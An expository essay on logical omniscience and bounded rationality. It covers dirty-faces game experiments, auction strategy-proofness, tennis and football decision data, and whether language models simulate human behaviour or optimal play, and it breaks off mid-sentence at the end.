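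## What happens when people miss the consequences of what they know?

In 1644 the French scholar Marin Mersenne included 2⁶⁷ − 1 in a list of prime numbers. Édouard Lucas proved in 1876 that it isn't prime, but his method didn't show which smaller numbers divide it. Frank Nelson Cole found them in 1903:

147,573,952,589,676,412,927 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287

Between 1876 and 1903, mathematicians knew that the number had factors and knew all the arithmetic that determines them, but they hadn't worked out what the factors were. A better memory or a clearer goal wouldn't have helped them.

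Standard models of ideal agents assume logical omniscience, which means that agents never miss a consequence of what they know. An agent who knows *p*, and knows that *p* implies *q*, also knows *q*, whatever follows from *q*, and so on. Such an agent who knew the rules of arithmetic would know the factors of every number. *Logical Omniscience at the Laboratory* (Bayer and Renou, 2016) quotes a 1950 passage in which Alan Turing called it a fallacy to think that a mind grasps all the consequences of a fact as soon as it encounters the fact, though he added that the assumption is often very useful.

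### The dirty-faces puzzle

Missing a consequence can also mislead other people, if they are counting on you to see it. The mathematician J. E. Littlewood published a puzzle about this in 1953. Three women in a railway carriage all have dirty faces and are laughing at each other. One of them realises that her own face must be dirty too.

In *Cognitive Hierarchies in Multi-Stage Games of Incomplete Information*, Lin (2025) describes a version of the dirty-faces game for experiments. Players can see one another's faces but not their own, and are told that at least one face is dirty. In each round, they simultaneously choose whether to wait or to claim that their own face is dirty. They earn money for a correct claim and lose money for a false one, so they should wait until they know their face is dirty.

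Suppose there are two players, Ann and Bob, and both have dirty faces.

1. Ann sees Bob's dirty face. Her own could be clean or dirty, so she waits. Bob waits for the same reason.
2. Ann then considers what Bob would have done if her face were clean. He would have seen no dirty face, realised that the announcement was about him, and claimed in round 1.
3. Bob waited, so Ann's face must be dirty. She claims in round 2, and so does Bob.

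Now add Cara, whose face is also dirty. Everyone waits in rounds 1 and 2, and Ann asks what would have happened if her own face were clean.

1. Bob would have seen only one dirty face, Cara's.
2. He would have reasoned that if his face were clean too, Cara would see no dirty faces and claim in round 1.
3. After Cara waited in round 1, he would have concluded that his face was dirty and claimed in round 2.
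4. He didn't, so Ann's face can't be clean. She claims in round 3, and Bob and Cara do the same.

In general, a player who sees *n* dirty faces needs *n* + 1 steps of reasoning to work out the state of her own.

The announcement tells the players something new, even though they can all see a dirty face already. When only Ann and Bob are playing, Ann doesn't know beforehand that Bob can see one, because her own face might be clean. Without the announcement, she couldn't conclude anything from his waiting.

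### How much doubt does it take?

With two players, Ann also has to be sure that Bob would have drawn the right conclusion if he had seen that her face was clean. With three, she has to be sure that Bob reasons perfectly and that he is sure Cara does. The solution for any number of players requires common knowledge of rationality: everyone is rational, everyone knows this, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Weber (2001), in *Behavior and Learning in the “Dirty Faces” Game*, calls this an extreme assumption. Without it, three perfect reasoners could all keep waiting because each suspects that another is slow at reasoning.

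A small doubt removes Ann's certainty, but she may still do best to claim. In an experiment by Chan (2007), in *Iterative Rationality in the Dirty Faces Game*, each face had a two-thirds chance of being dirty. A correct claim in round 1 earned 100 points and a false one cost 400, so a claim was worthwhile for anyone more than 80% sure. Suppose Bob always waits when he sees a dirty face, and waits by mistake with probability *d* when he sees a clean one. After he waits, Bayes' rule gives

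P(Ann's face is dirty) = (2/3) / (2/3 + *d*/3) = 2 / (2 + *d*)

This is above 80% whenever *d* is below one half. In Chan's two-player games, 94% of players who saw a clean face correctly claimed. With partners like that, Ann could be about 97% sure after round 1, so she should claim.

### What players do

Only 62% of the players in those games who saw a dirty face acted as the reasoning requires. Weber had found similar results with students from two Californian universities. In his games, 87% of choices were correct when just one of the two faces was dirty, but only 53% of second-round choices were correct when both were.

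Chan suspected that Weber's payoffs had caused some of the mistakes. The payoffs stayed the same from round to round, so a player who knew that her face was dirty lost nothing by waiting, and her partner couldn't safely conclude anything from her waiting. Chan reduced the payoffs by 20% each round, but the corresponding figures, 86% and 56%, were hardly different from Weber's.

Players might fail because they can't do the reasoning or because they don't trust their partners to do it. To tell which, Bayer and Renou replaced the partners with computers. Each of their 249 participants wore an imaginary red or white hat and played with three computers. The instructions stressed that the computers always gave the logically correct answer. Grehl and Tutić (2015), in *Experimental Evidence on Iterated Reasoning in Games*, had 269 participants play both with a perfectly logical program and with one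 another. The table gives the share who reasoned correctly, by the number of reasoning steps needed.

| Experiment | Partners | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan, two players | People | 94% | 62% | – | – |
| Chan, three players | People | 92% | 52% | 55% | – |
| Bayer and Renou | Computers | 99% | 75% | 44% | 40% |
| Grehl and Tutić | Computers | 95% | 49% | 21% | 12% |
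| Grehl and Tutić | People | 78% | 70% | 22% | 7% |

Practice may explain some of the difference between the two experiments with computers. Many of Bayer and Renou's participants did all the puzzles twice, and they did better the second time even when nobody had told them which answers were right. Grehl and Tutić gave no feedback between games and tried to minimize learning.

Grehl and Tutić's participants did worse with perfect partners on two-step puzzles, and about equally badly with or without them on three-step puzzles. If distrust were the main problem, they should have done much better with perfect partners. The researchers concluded that beliefs about partners were irrelevant to the failures in this game. Chan thought distrust did play a part, because success on two-step puzzles was lower in groups of three than in pairs, and a larger group contains more people to doubt. But a larger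 group also gives each player more to think through, which could explain the same result.

Distrust of other players' rationality may matter more in other games. The standard assumption is that players are rational and believe each other to be rational. *Is Bounded Reasoning about Rationality Driven by Limited Ability?* reports an experiment in which at least 60% of participants departed from this assumption for reasons other than a limited ability to reason about each other. But distrust can't explain mistakes against a computer that players know to be perfect.

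Bayer and Renou's participants did almost as well with four steps of reasoning as with three, and Chan's did no worse with three than with two. According to *The Dirty Faces Game Revisited*, which uses the same data as Chan, people facing two or more steps either reason all the way to the solution or fail. This makes sense if the hard part is seeing the principle, which a player can then reapply at each further step. Grehl and Tutić's results fit this explanation less well, because success kept falling as the puzzles got longer.

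Their participants found it particularly hard to learn from someone's silence. In the three-step puzzles with the program, 32% succeeded when their own faces were clean and 11% when their faces were dirty. Players with clean faces saw the others announce that they were dirty and could reason about how they knew, while players with dirty faces had to notice that the others still didn't know and reason about why.

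Some players also seem to have broken the chain on purpose. In the games between people, 24 participants who could tell at once that their own faces were dirty said they didn't know. Grehl and Tutić suspect that they wanted to trick the others. In the next round, 71 of their 92 co-players wrongly announced that their own faces were dirty. These co-players had reasoned correctly from what they saw, but they wrongly assumed that anyone who could tell their own face was dirty would say so.

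### Reasoning about things that haven't happened

A player who sees her partner wait can try to explain why. Lin tested what happens when she has to imagine her partner waiting instead. He recruited 118 students to play the two-person game for up to five rounds. Some played one round at a time. The others chose a complete plan in advance, such as "claim in round 3" or "always wait", and a computer carried it out.

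The two versions are logically equivalent. Over 80% of players who saw a clean face claimed immediately in both versions. But among players who saw a dirty face and didn't claim in round 1, 60% claimed in round 2 when they played round by round, compared with 22% when they planned ahead. More than a third of the planners who saw a dirty face chose to always wait.

Part of this gap could come from careless players choosing at random. Someone who flips a coin each round claims in round 2 half the time, while someone who picks randomly from the five plans that start with waiting does so only a fifth of the time. Lin's model includes such players and others who take them into account, and he used earlier data to estimate how large a gap it would predict. In four of his six games, it predicted gaps of about 3 to 7 percentage points, but the actual gaps were 30 to 43 points. In another game, it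 predicted that planners would claim more often, but they claimed much less often.

Ignacio Esponda and Emanuel Vespa found a similar difficulty in a 2014 voting experiment. In a simplified version, a voter and two computers vote on whether a hidden ball is red or blue, and the voter wins a prize if the majority is right. The computers are programmed to always vote red if the ball is red, but if it is blue, each votes blue only half the time. The voter's choice matters only when the computers disagree, which happens only if the ball is blue. She should therefore vote blue, even if most balls are red.

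Between 50% and 80% of the participants voted badly, depending on how much feedback they received. They did much better when they could see the computers' votes first. They could learn from a disagreement that had happened, but struggled to learn from one they had to imagine.

Martínez-Marquina, Niederle and Vespa showed in 2019 that uncertainty adds to the difficulty. Suppose a company is equally likely to be worth 20 or 120 to its owner, who will accept any offer of at least that value. The company is worth 50% more to the buyer. If she offers 20, she gets only the cheap company, so she gains 10 half the time, an average gain of 5. If she offers 120, she gains 60 on the valuable company but loses 90 on the cheap one, an average loss of 15.

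In another version of the problem, there are two companies, one of each kind, and the buyer's offer goes to both. Offering 20 gains 10 in total, and offering 120 loses 30. The arithmetic is the same as before, except that the buyer adds the two results instead of averaging them. But people chose well much more often when both companies definitely existed, because they could evaluate two real cases more easily than two possible ones.

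### Why people bid too much

In a second-price auction, everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The best strategy is to bid exactly what the object is worth to you. The table shows why for a bidder who values it at $10.

| Highest rival bid | Gain from bidding $9 | Gain from bidding $10 | Gain from bidding $11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8.00 | $2.00 | $2.00 | $2.00 |
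| $9.50 | 0 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| $10.50 | 0 | 0 | −$0.50 |
| $12.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Her bid determines whether she wins, but not what she pays. Raising it above $10 changes the result only when the highest rival bid is between $10 and her new bid, and she then pays more than the object is worth to her. Bidding $10 is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning it is best whatever the others do.

In a rising-price auction, a clock shows a price that goes up until only one bidder is left. Someone who values the object at $10 should stay in until the price reaches $10 and then drop out. If everyone does this, the same person wins and pays the same price as in the sealed auction.

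An optimal-agent simulator produces the same advice for the rising-price auction and the sealed one. Real bidders quickly learn to follow it in the rising-price auction but often don't in the sealed one. In sealed auctions that John Kagel and Dan Levin studied in 1993, 62% of bids were above the bidder's value, 30% were about equal to it and 8% were below.

*Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Li, 2017) explains the difference by what a bidder has to imagine. When the clock shows $8, a bidder who values the object at $10 gets nothing if she drops out. If she stays in and plans to leave at $10, at worst she also gets nothing. Once the price is above $10, she gets nothing by dropping out and can't do better by staying in. In both cases, the worst result of the right choice is at least as good as the best result of the wrong one. Li calls a strategy obviously dominant if this is true at every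 point where a player might depart from it.

Bidding $10 in a sealed auction doesn't pass this test, because the best result of bidding $11 (winning at a very low price) is better than the worst result of bidding $10 (losing). To see that $10 is the better bid, the bidder has to compare the two bids for each possible rival bid, as in the table. Li proved that the obviously dominant strategies are exactly those that someone can recognise as dominant without such case-by-case comparisons.

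He tested the idea on 144 students in groups of four. For each auction, he measured how far the final price was from what it would have been if everyone had played the dominant strategy. He also ran a game in which players shared out four money prizes whose values they could all see. In one version, they submitted rankings, and a computer gave each player in turn the highest-ranked prize left on that player's list. In the other, they took turns picking a prize. Another 404 students played the prize game once, for prizes of up to $15.

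| Test | Dominant but not obvious | Obviously dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Auction rounds 1–5, average price error | $8.04 | $3.19 |
| Auction rounds 6–10, average price error | $4.99 | $1.77 |
| Prize game over ten rounds, wrong outcomes | 36% | 7% |
| Prize game played once, wrong outcomes | 40% | 8% |

The auction errors are large compared with the winner's expected profit under perfect play, which was only about $4. In the prize game, players only had to list four sums of money from largest to smallest, yet 29% of the lists in the ten-round version contained mistakes. Models such as level-*k*, in which players think only a few steps ahead, don't explain these errors. The best choice doesn't depend on what the others do, so these models predict perfect play in every version.

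Li may be wrong about why the rising clock helps. In *Why people fail to see their dominant strategy in strategy-proof auctions*, Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch tested some intermediate kinds of auction. In one, people submitted sealed bids and then watched a clock rise past their bids. On Li's theory, bidding live should make the difference, but it had no significant effect by itself. Watching the clock helped, and so did seeing when other bidders dropped out. The researchers concluded that even when the dominant strategy is obvious in Li's sense, people discover it from feedback rather than simply seeing it.

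This is good evidence against Li's explanation of the auctions. But it doesn't explain why people did far better when they took turns in the prize game, which they played only once, with no feedback to learn from.

### Making room for missed consequences

Leonard Savage recognised that logical omniscience, the assumption that people know everything that follows from what they know, was a problem for his theory of decision-making. To comply fully with the theory, someone betting on a remote digit of π would have to calculate the digit, even if the calculation cost more than the prize.

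In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed a more realistic kind of probability, based on what is possible as far as a person knows instead of what is logically possible. She may know *p*, and know that *p* implies *q*, but not yet have inferred *q*, so she can still be unsure about it. She can therefore give a 10% chance to the trillionth digit of π being 7, and pay up to $1 for a ticket that wins $10 if it is. An omniscient agent would have to give it a probability of 0 or 1.

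Hacking's rule allows for real people's ignorance, and they can come much closer to obeying it than to obeying Savage's. But it places few constraints on them. Someone could obey it while giving 7 a 50% chance and dividing the rest among the other nine digits. The rule also doesn't specify when a calculation is worth doing.

Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern took a different approach in the 1980s. Their logics of awareness separate a person's implicit knowledge, which includes every consequence of what she knows, from her explicit knowledge, which includes only the consequences she is aware of. Being aware of a consequence might mean having thought of it, or being able to work it out in the time available. In 1900, mathematicians knew the factors of 2⁶⁷ − 1 implicitly but not explicitly.

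This approach describes the gap but doesn't predict where it will be, because the modeller has to supply the list of things the person is aware of. For a player in the dirty-faces game, that list would have to come from experiments. The approach also has trouble with Mersenne's mistake about the number, because in the basic model people explicitly believe only things that follow from their information, and a false statement of arithmetic can't follow from consistent information.

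Impossible worlds can represent Mersenne's mistake about 2⁶⁷ − 1. Logicians often model knowledge with a set of possible worlds, and say that a person knows whatever is true in every world that fits her information. The truths of arithmetic hold in every possible world, so in this model she knows all of them. In 1975 Jaakko Hintikka defended adding worlds where logic fails. The worlds that fit Mersenne's beliefs can then include one in which 2⁶⁷ − 1 is prime.

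If any collection of statements can count as a world, however, the model fits any beliefs and so predicts nothing. Requiring people to draw every conclusion that is one step away would exclude worlds with obvious contradictions, but each new conclusion puts others within one step, so applying the requirement repeatedly makes people omniscient again. Limiting the number of steps avoids this problem. The limit can serve as a modest ideal for someone with little time, or as a description of how people reason if experiments show how many steps they take. The dirty-faces results suggest that no single limit would fit everyone.

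*Logical Induction*, which Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues published in 2016, offers a standard for a reasoner that keeps improving. They imagine a market in mathematical statements, where a share pays $1 if its statement is true. The reasoner sets the prices, which are its probabilities, and updates them every day. The traders are computer programs that run reasonably fast, and the prices meet the standard if none of these traders can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

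Suppose the reasoner keeps pricing "this remote digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents for each new digit. If about a tenth of the digits are 7s, a trader who sells one share per digit will gain about 20 cents per share on average, and the trader's total profit will grow without limit. To prevent this, the prices have to approach 10 cents, unless a fast program can find a pattern in the digits. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can meet the standard. Its probabilities converge and eventually become consistent with the laws of logic, and it can assign a high probability to a theorem before finding a proof.

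This ideal is more attainable than omniscience, but only in principle. The program is far too slow to use, and its guarantees concern the long run, so it could still be badly wrong on any particular day. It also doesn't describe people, who can keep overbidding when the simple rule "bid what it's worth to you" would save them money.

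## When do optimal-agent models predict people well?

Many economists base forecasts on optimal agents, although they know real people make mistakes. Milton Friedman gave the best-known defence of this practice in a 1953 essay, arguing that we should judge a model by how well it predicts, whether or not people think the way it assumes. A later book about the essay, *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, calls it the most cited and controversial work on method in twentieth-century economics.

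### The billiard player

Friedman's famous example is an expert billiard player, who shoots *as if* he had solved the equations for how the balls roll and bounce and found the best angle. He may never have seen these equations, but we should still be able to predict his shots well by solving them, because someone who didn't usually find roughly the same angles wouldn't be an expert.

Friedman said the same about firms. An owner may set prices by habit, but a firm whose habits lose money will probably close. The firms that survive therefore behave roughly as if they had worked out how to make the most profit.

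He didn't claim such models work everywhere. The formula for an object falling in a vacuum works well for a ball dropped from a roof but poorly for a feather, so anyone who uses it needs to know when air resistance matters. Similarly, users of an optimal-agent model need to know when people's limits matter.

The standard objection is that a model that predicts well in familiar cases may not do so in new ones. Suppose the billiard player moves to a table with a slight slope. A player who had been solving equations could account for the slope, but one who relies on practice will miss for a while. We can't tell which kind of player he is from his record on level tables. This is a problem for economists, who often want an optimal model because conditions are about to change.

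### What brings people close to the optimum?

Practice can bring people's behavior close to what an optimal-agent model predicts, if they find out quickly how well each attempt went. Selection can do the same even when nobody learns. Suppose half the trade in a town goes to shops whose pricing rule makes them grow by 5% a year, and half to shops whose rule makes them shrink by 5% a year. After 20 years, the shops with the better rule have 88% of the trade, although no shopkeeper has changed rules.

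Noble (2008), in *Simulating bounded rationality*, argues that optimality models are best understood as showing which of several given behaviours is likely to dominate in a particular environment. The modeller doesn't have to assume that the agents are rational. But selection can only spread a behaviour that some agent already uses.

Optimal-agent models predict people better when the stakes are high, because people have a reason to think harder and pay for advice, though they can still get the answer wrong. The models also predict better when the problem is simple, as in a rising-price auction, because people have fewer ways to make mistakes.

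### Serving in tennis

Professional tennis combines practice, selection and high stakes. The server aims left or right, and the receiver tries to guess which. Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023), in *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, illustrate the problem with these chances that the server wins the point:

| | Receiver favours left | Receiver favours right |
|---|---|---|
| Serve left | 58% | 79% |
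| Serve right | 73% | 49% |

If the receiver favours left with probability *q*, the server's chances are

left: 0.58*q* + 0.79(1 − *q*)

right: 0.73*q* + 0.49(1 − *q*)

The server wins 65% of points whether serving left or right when the receiver favours the left with probability *q* = 2/3. A receiver who favoured each side half the time would lose 68.5% of points on serves to the left, and a server who noticed could aim there every time. In equilibrium, the server must therefore win equally often with serves in both directions. Researchers can check this without knowing which side the receiver favoured.

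In 2001, Mark Walker and John Wooders compared win rates on serves to the left and right, using about 3,000 serves from ten men's tennis matches, and found that they fitted the equal rates equilibrium predicts. With so few matches, they could have missed small departures from equilibrium. Gauriot and colleagues repeated the test with 465,262 serves recorded by a ball-tracking system in men's and women's matches. On men's first serves from the right-hand side of the court, servers won 65.0% of points when they aimed left and 64.7% when they aimed right. Averages like these could hide opposite mistakes by different players, so the researchers also compared the two directions for each server in each match. For men, the differences between directions were no larger than chance would produce.

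Women's results fitted equilibrium less well. Serves in the two directions won about equally often against higher-ranked women, but the researchers clearly rejected equal win rates against lower-ranked women. They suspect that selection is stronger among men. Men serve faster, so a man who receives badly may never reach the top tournaments, while a woman can make up for it later in the rally. The women still came much closer to equilibrium than students did in a well-known card-game experiment.

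Equilibrium also requires servers to be unpredictable. The professionals did worse at this, because both men and women changed direction too often. Among players who serve equally often to each side, a man who has just served right serves right again about 42% of the time, and a woman about 34%. Higher-ranked men were less predictable than lower-ranked men.

Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, challenge the favorable evidence from win rates. They added a third option, serving at the receiver's body, and allowed the chance of success to depend on the score and on the directions of the previous two serves. They also looked at who won each service game, which takes at least four points. Small advantages add up over a game, so a server who wins 55% of points instead of 50% wins 62.3% of games instead of 50%.

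This test rejected equilibrium for all 99 combinations of tennis server, receiver and court surface in the study. According to the study's calculations, Rafael Nadal could raise his chance of winning a service game against Novak Djokovic from 71% to 91.5% just by changing where he aimed. In most cases, the servers' choices were nearly optimal given what they seemed to believe, but they were wrong about how well each serve would work.

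The size of these gains is doubtful. The calculation assumes that Djokovic wouldn't adapt, and Anderson and colleagues say that receivers eventually would. The optimizer's curse may also inflate the figures. The researchers tested the best strategy on 500 random variations of their estimated chances of success, but the variations were centred on the same estimates, so this can't remove all of the upward bias. Testing the strategy on new matches would be better.

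The two studies conflict less than they appear to. An equilibrium model can predict very well how often serves to each side win points, but a coach looking for an edge needs to know how a particular player actually serves.

### Does the skill carry over?

Gauriot and colleagues review several tests of whether experts also play well in unfamiliar games, as a billiard player would have to on a sloping table. A 2008 study reported that professional footballers played equilibrium strategies in abstract laboratory games. A second team couldn't replicate this, and Wooders argued that even the original data didn't fit equilibrium.

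In the centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to end the game and take the larger share of a growing pot, or to pass. Backward induction implies that the first player should end the game immediately. A 2011 study found that expert chess players played much like students, even though they are used to thinking ahead.

### Fourth down

American football is a harder case for Friedman. A team has four attempts, or downs, to advance ten yards. If it tries to gain the remaining yards on fourth down and fails, the opponents get the ball where the play ended. Teams therefore usually kick on fourth down, either for a three-point field goal or to send the ball far down the field.

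In *Do Firms Maximize?*, Romer (2005) used 732 professional football games to estimate how many points each field position is worth. A position's value is the points a team can expect to score before the next position, plus the value of that next position, or minus it if the opponents then have the ball.

Suppose a team is two yards from the goal line. A field goal is almost certain. It earns 3 points but gives the opponents the next kick-off, which is worth 0.6 to them, so its net value is 2.4. Trying for a touchdown succeeds about three times in seven and is then worth 7 − 0.6 = 6.4. If it fails, the opponents start right next to their own goal line, which is such a bad position that it is worth about 1.5 points to the team that failed. Going for the touchdown is therefore worth

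3/7 × 6.4 + 4/7 × 1.5 ≈ 3.6

On fourth and goal from the 2-yard line early in a game, trying for a touchdown beats kicking a field goal if it has more than about an 18% chance of success. Romer estimated that trying for the touchdown would raise a team's chance of winning by 3 percentage points, which is a lot for one play. Teams in his sample faced this choice nine times and kicked every time.

Over the whole field, coaches kicked on 959 of the 1,068 fourth downs where going for it was better on average. They rarely made the opposite mistake, going for it on only 9 of the 1,604 where kicking was better. A simulator of an optimal coach would therefore have predicted 64% of these decisions correctly, compared with 96% for a rule that always predicted a kick.

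Coaches had a lot at stake, since they earned about $3 million a year on average and more than a fifth of them were replaced annually. But they had little chance to learn from experience, because hardly anyone tried the alternative to kicking. Selection was also weak, because teams that kicked too much were competing against others that did the same.

Romer left open whether coaches were making mistakes or wanted something besides winning. *Learning Risk Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) explores the second possibility by assuming that coaches choose optimally and estimating how much risk they accept. Under that assumption, they are more cautious in their own half of the field and have become bolder over the years. This may be true, but estimating people's risk preferences from their choices can't rule out that the choices were mistakes.

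Critics also doubted that the gains were as large as Romer thought. Scientific American quoted Aaron Schatz, editor of a football statistics website, who said that opponents would defend differently against a team that often went for it on fourth down. Romer had estimated the chances of success from third-down plays, because fourth-down attempts were so rare.

Coaches were slow to respond. An ESPN columnist complained that professional football found it easier to resist the idea than to rethink, and *What was lost?*, which covers work up to 2015, reported no known evidence that Romer's article had changed coaches' decisions. But in the 2025 season, teams went for it a record 30.75 times on average, up from 16.72 ten years earlier, according to PFF's *Identifying the NFL’s most and least aggressive teams on fourth down*. The season is now one game longer, so the rise per game is about 73%.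 WTOP News' *NFL’s wild-card weekend was full of fourth-down fun and folly* (2026) reports that punts, the long kicks that give the ball away, fell to a record low of 3.55 per team per game.

The optimal model probably predicts football coaches' fourth-down decisions better than it used to, perhaps partly because coaches now consult such models. But how often a team goes for it doesn't show how often its coach chooses correctly. Seattle has gone for it less than any other team since 2021, yet PFF's model mostly agrees with its decisions.

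### Random traders in an efficient market

An optimal-agent model can also predict a group's outcome well when no one in the group behaves optimally. In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (1993), Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder replaced human traders with computer programs that named prices at random. The programs had no memory and didn't try to make a profit, but they could never pay more than an item was worth to them or sell it for less than it cost them. With this one rule, the market produced close to 100% of the possible gains from trade.

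For example, one buyer values an item at $100 and another at $60, while one seller's cost is $20 and another's is $70. The largest possible gain is $80, from a single trade between the $100 buyer and the $20 seller. If the $100 buyer instead trades with the $70 seller, and the $60 buyer with the $20 seller, the gains are $30 and $40, or $70 in total. The $60 buyer and the $70 seller can't trade with each other, because at least one of them would lose money, which the rule forbids. So if the traders keep going until no permitted trade remains, they get at least 87.5% of the possible gain, however randomly they behave.

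The standard model of a competitive market predicts one trade at a price between $60 and $70, but random traders could agree on $25 or $95. The model is a good guide to the total gain, but it may be a poor guide to the price any particular person pays. Efficient markets are weak evidence that the people in them are rational, since random programs can produce nearly the same efficiency.

### Predicting people by assuming they are sensible

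We rely on rough optimal models in everyday life too. If a neighbour runs towards the station with a suitcase, we expect her to board a train. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of predicting the intentional stance. We treat someone as a rational agent and work out what she ought to believe, given what she has seen, and what she ought to want, given her needs. We then predict that she will do what makes sense given those beliefs and desires.

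Dennett pointed out that the practical way to predict a chess computer is to assume it will choose a good move, because finding a good move is much easier than tracing its circuits. But an engine's calculations do little to predict the moves of weak human players. Similarly, to predict what a neighbour will do when she has misread a timetable, we need to know about her mistake as well as her goal.

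Another way to predict her is to imagine being her. The philosopher Jane Heal compared this to testing a model aircraft in a wind tunnel. If two people's minds work alike, one can imagine having the other's beliefs and wishes, see what decision follows, and expect the other to make it. This could have an advantage over the intentional stance, because a predictor who shares a bias with her might reproduce it without knowing they have it.

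Stich and Nichols (1997), in *Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation*, discuss experiments in which people mispredict how much they or others will ask for something they own. People who picked their own lottery ticket ask for more money to give it up than people who were handed one. Participants who watched a video of someone in one of these situations didn't predict the difference. In another experiment, people imagined owning a mug and stated the lowest price they would accept for it. When they were given a real mug shortly afterwards, they asked for more.

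Heal's explanation was that imagination can only follow steps that are rational, or at least make some sense to the person taking them. Owning a mug doesn't make it a better mug, so imagining that you own it won't make you want it more. If she is right, this kind of simulation is closer to an optimal-agent model than it first appears.

Stich and Nichols object that she stretches "rational" to fit the results. Suppose two travellers are stuck in the same traffic jam, and one misses his flight by 5 minutes and the other by 30. Almost everyone (96%) predicts that the first will be more upset, and they are probably right. But both men have lost the same thing, and neither could have done anything about it. The only apparent reason to call this reaction more rational than growing attached to a mug is that people can predict it.

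They suggest keeping Heal's idea without the restriction to rational steps. Imaginary beliefs and desires may set off some of the same mental processes as real ones but not others, and only experiments can show which. This seems the safer view, although it doesn't tell a forecaster which mistakes imagination will miss. When practical, the forecaster can avoid the problem by getting into the real situation. For example, someone who wants to know what mug owners will charge can acquire a mug and see how it feels to sell it.

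### When is the optimal model a good first guess?

Without good records of behaviour, a forecaster has to start somewhere. The optimal model is a reasonable choice under these conditions, and more so when several hold together:

- People practise the task often and see the results quickly. A tennis server knows within seconds who won the point, but a coach who always kicks never finds out what would have happened otherwise.
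- Poor performers drop out, and some of their rivals already do better. Both seem to be true of men's tennis. In football, almost every team was making the same choice.
- The task is the one people have practised. Chess experts' ability to plan ahead didn't carry over to the centipede game.
- The forecaster knows what people are trying to achieve. Tennis players want to win the point, whereas a cautious coach might also be protecting his job.
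- The forecast concerns an average or a total. Equilibrium gives men's win rates almost exactly but misses their habit of switching sides, and a market can be efficient even if its traders choose prices at random.

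## Do language models simulate what people do or what they should do?

A language model is a program that predicts text. In pretraining, the first stage of its training, it learns to continue a huge collection of mostly human writing and picks up people's mistakes in the process. Developers then train this "base" model further, rewarding it for following instructions and giving correct, helpful answers. Pretraining therefore pushes a model towards being a behaviour simulator, while the later training pushes it towards being an optimal-agent simulator. Researchers who use chatbots as stand-ins for survey respondents, customers or negotiators need to know which kind of simulator they are using.

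*Diversity without Fidelity* (Andric, 2026) calls these two roles the sampler and the solver. A sampler should reproduce the range of things people plausibly do, including conceding late and settling for poor deals, while a solver should find the best move.

### Before and after the later training

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata et al., 2026) tested models on transcripts of hundreds of psychology experiments, with 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants. In one experiment, participants pressed one key if a string such as "seaplane" or "bunkpunk" was an English word, and another if it wasn't. The paper scored each model by the log probability it gave to what the person actually did.

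In almost every comparison across three families of open models, the base model predicted people better than its further-trained versions did. The gap averaged 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for models trained to reason step by step towards correct answers, and 0.07 for models trained to process images.

These effects are small by a common rule of thumb, which counts even 0.2 as small. If both models' scores followed bell curves with the same spread, a gap of 0.14 would mean that a random score from the base model beat a random score from the reasoning model about 54% of the time.

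But the gap is consistent, and it has grown. In instruction-tuned Qwen models, it was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models improved over the same period, so the wider gap doesn't necessarily mean that newer chatbots predict people worse than older ones.

After further training, models' most probable answer matched people's choices less often. Overconfidence alone therefore can't explain the gap between base and further-trained models, because giving too little probability to other answers wouldn't change how often the most probable one matched. The gap was largest in experiments on language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models learn the shortcuts people use in reasoning, and that later training replaces these with correct answers.

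Many researchers try to make a model more human-like by describing the person it should imitate. Binz and colleagues added each participant's age, gender, nationality, education, diagnoses and questionnaire results when available. This changed the fit by between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations, and it didn't help even in experiments where people of different ages are known to behave differently. Such descriptions might still help predict how groups behave.

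Further training can make a model more human-like. Researchers trained the language model Centaur on human choices from an earlier, smaller version of the same collection. On experiments outside its training data, its fit improved by an average of 0.28 standard deviations, twice as much as reasoning training had lowered the fit of other models.

### Asking for a forecast

In *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), 45 models had to predict how a group of people would divide among the possible answers to a question. The questions came from 20 data sets, covering moral dilemmas, gambles, opinion surveys and more. The score is roughly

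100 × (1 − model's error / error of an even split)

where the error is the share of answers that would have to move to make the prediction right. Suppose 60% of responders accept an offer and 40% refuse. An even split is off by 10 percentage points. A model that predicts 55% acceptance is off by 5 and scores 50, while one that predicts 99% is off by 39 and scores −290.

The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below zero. Letting Claude think for longer before answering didn't help (39.5).

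Among large models, the instruction-tuned versions did better than the base versions. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, scored 27.6 with instruction tuning and 13.3 without. This seems to conflict with Binz and colleagues' tests, in which the same base model predicted people best of all, but the two teams obtained the predictions differently. Hu and colleagues read the base models' probabilities directly, but asked the tuned models to state percentages, such as "Option A: 30%". The tuned models did much better this way than when the researchers read their probabilities directly.

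A model that states what percentage of people would make each choice is forecasting, and a forecast can be checked against what people actually do. Training that rewards right answers may therefore improve its forecasts, even while making the model's own choices less human-like. Scores also correlated at 0.94 with results on a test of difficult knowledge questions. A researcher using a chatbot may get better results by asking how 100 people would divide than by having it play one person 100 times.

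However, tuning improved predictions on questions where most people agreed but worsened them where people were divided. Hu and colleagues attribute the improvement to better instruction-following and the decline to a narrower range of answers.

### Right on average

*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) repeated nine experiments on business decisions with language models in place of people. The models often reproduced the main effect. For example, people selling in an auction tend to set a higher minimum price when there are more bidders, and so did the models, although in theory the best minimum doesn't depend on the number of bidders. But the spread of the models' answers often differed from that of people's. Adjusting how randomly the models chose their words reduced this difference fairly consistently, while asking them to reason step by step helped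 in some experiments and hurt in others. The study included no models specially trained to reason.

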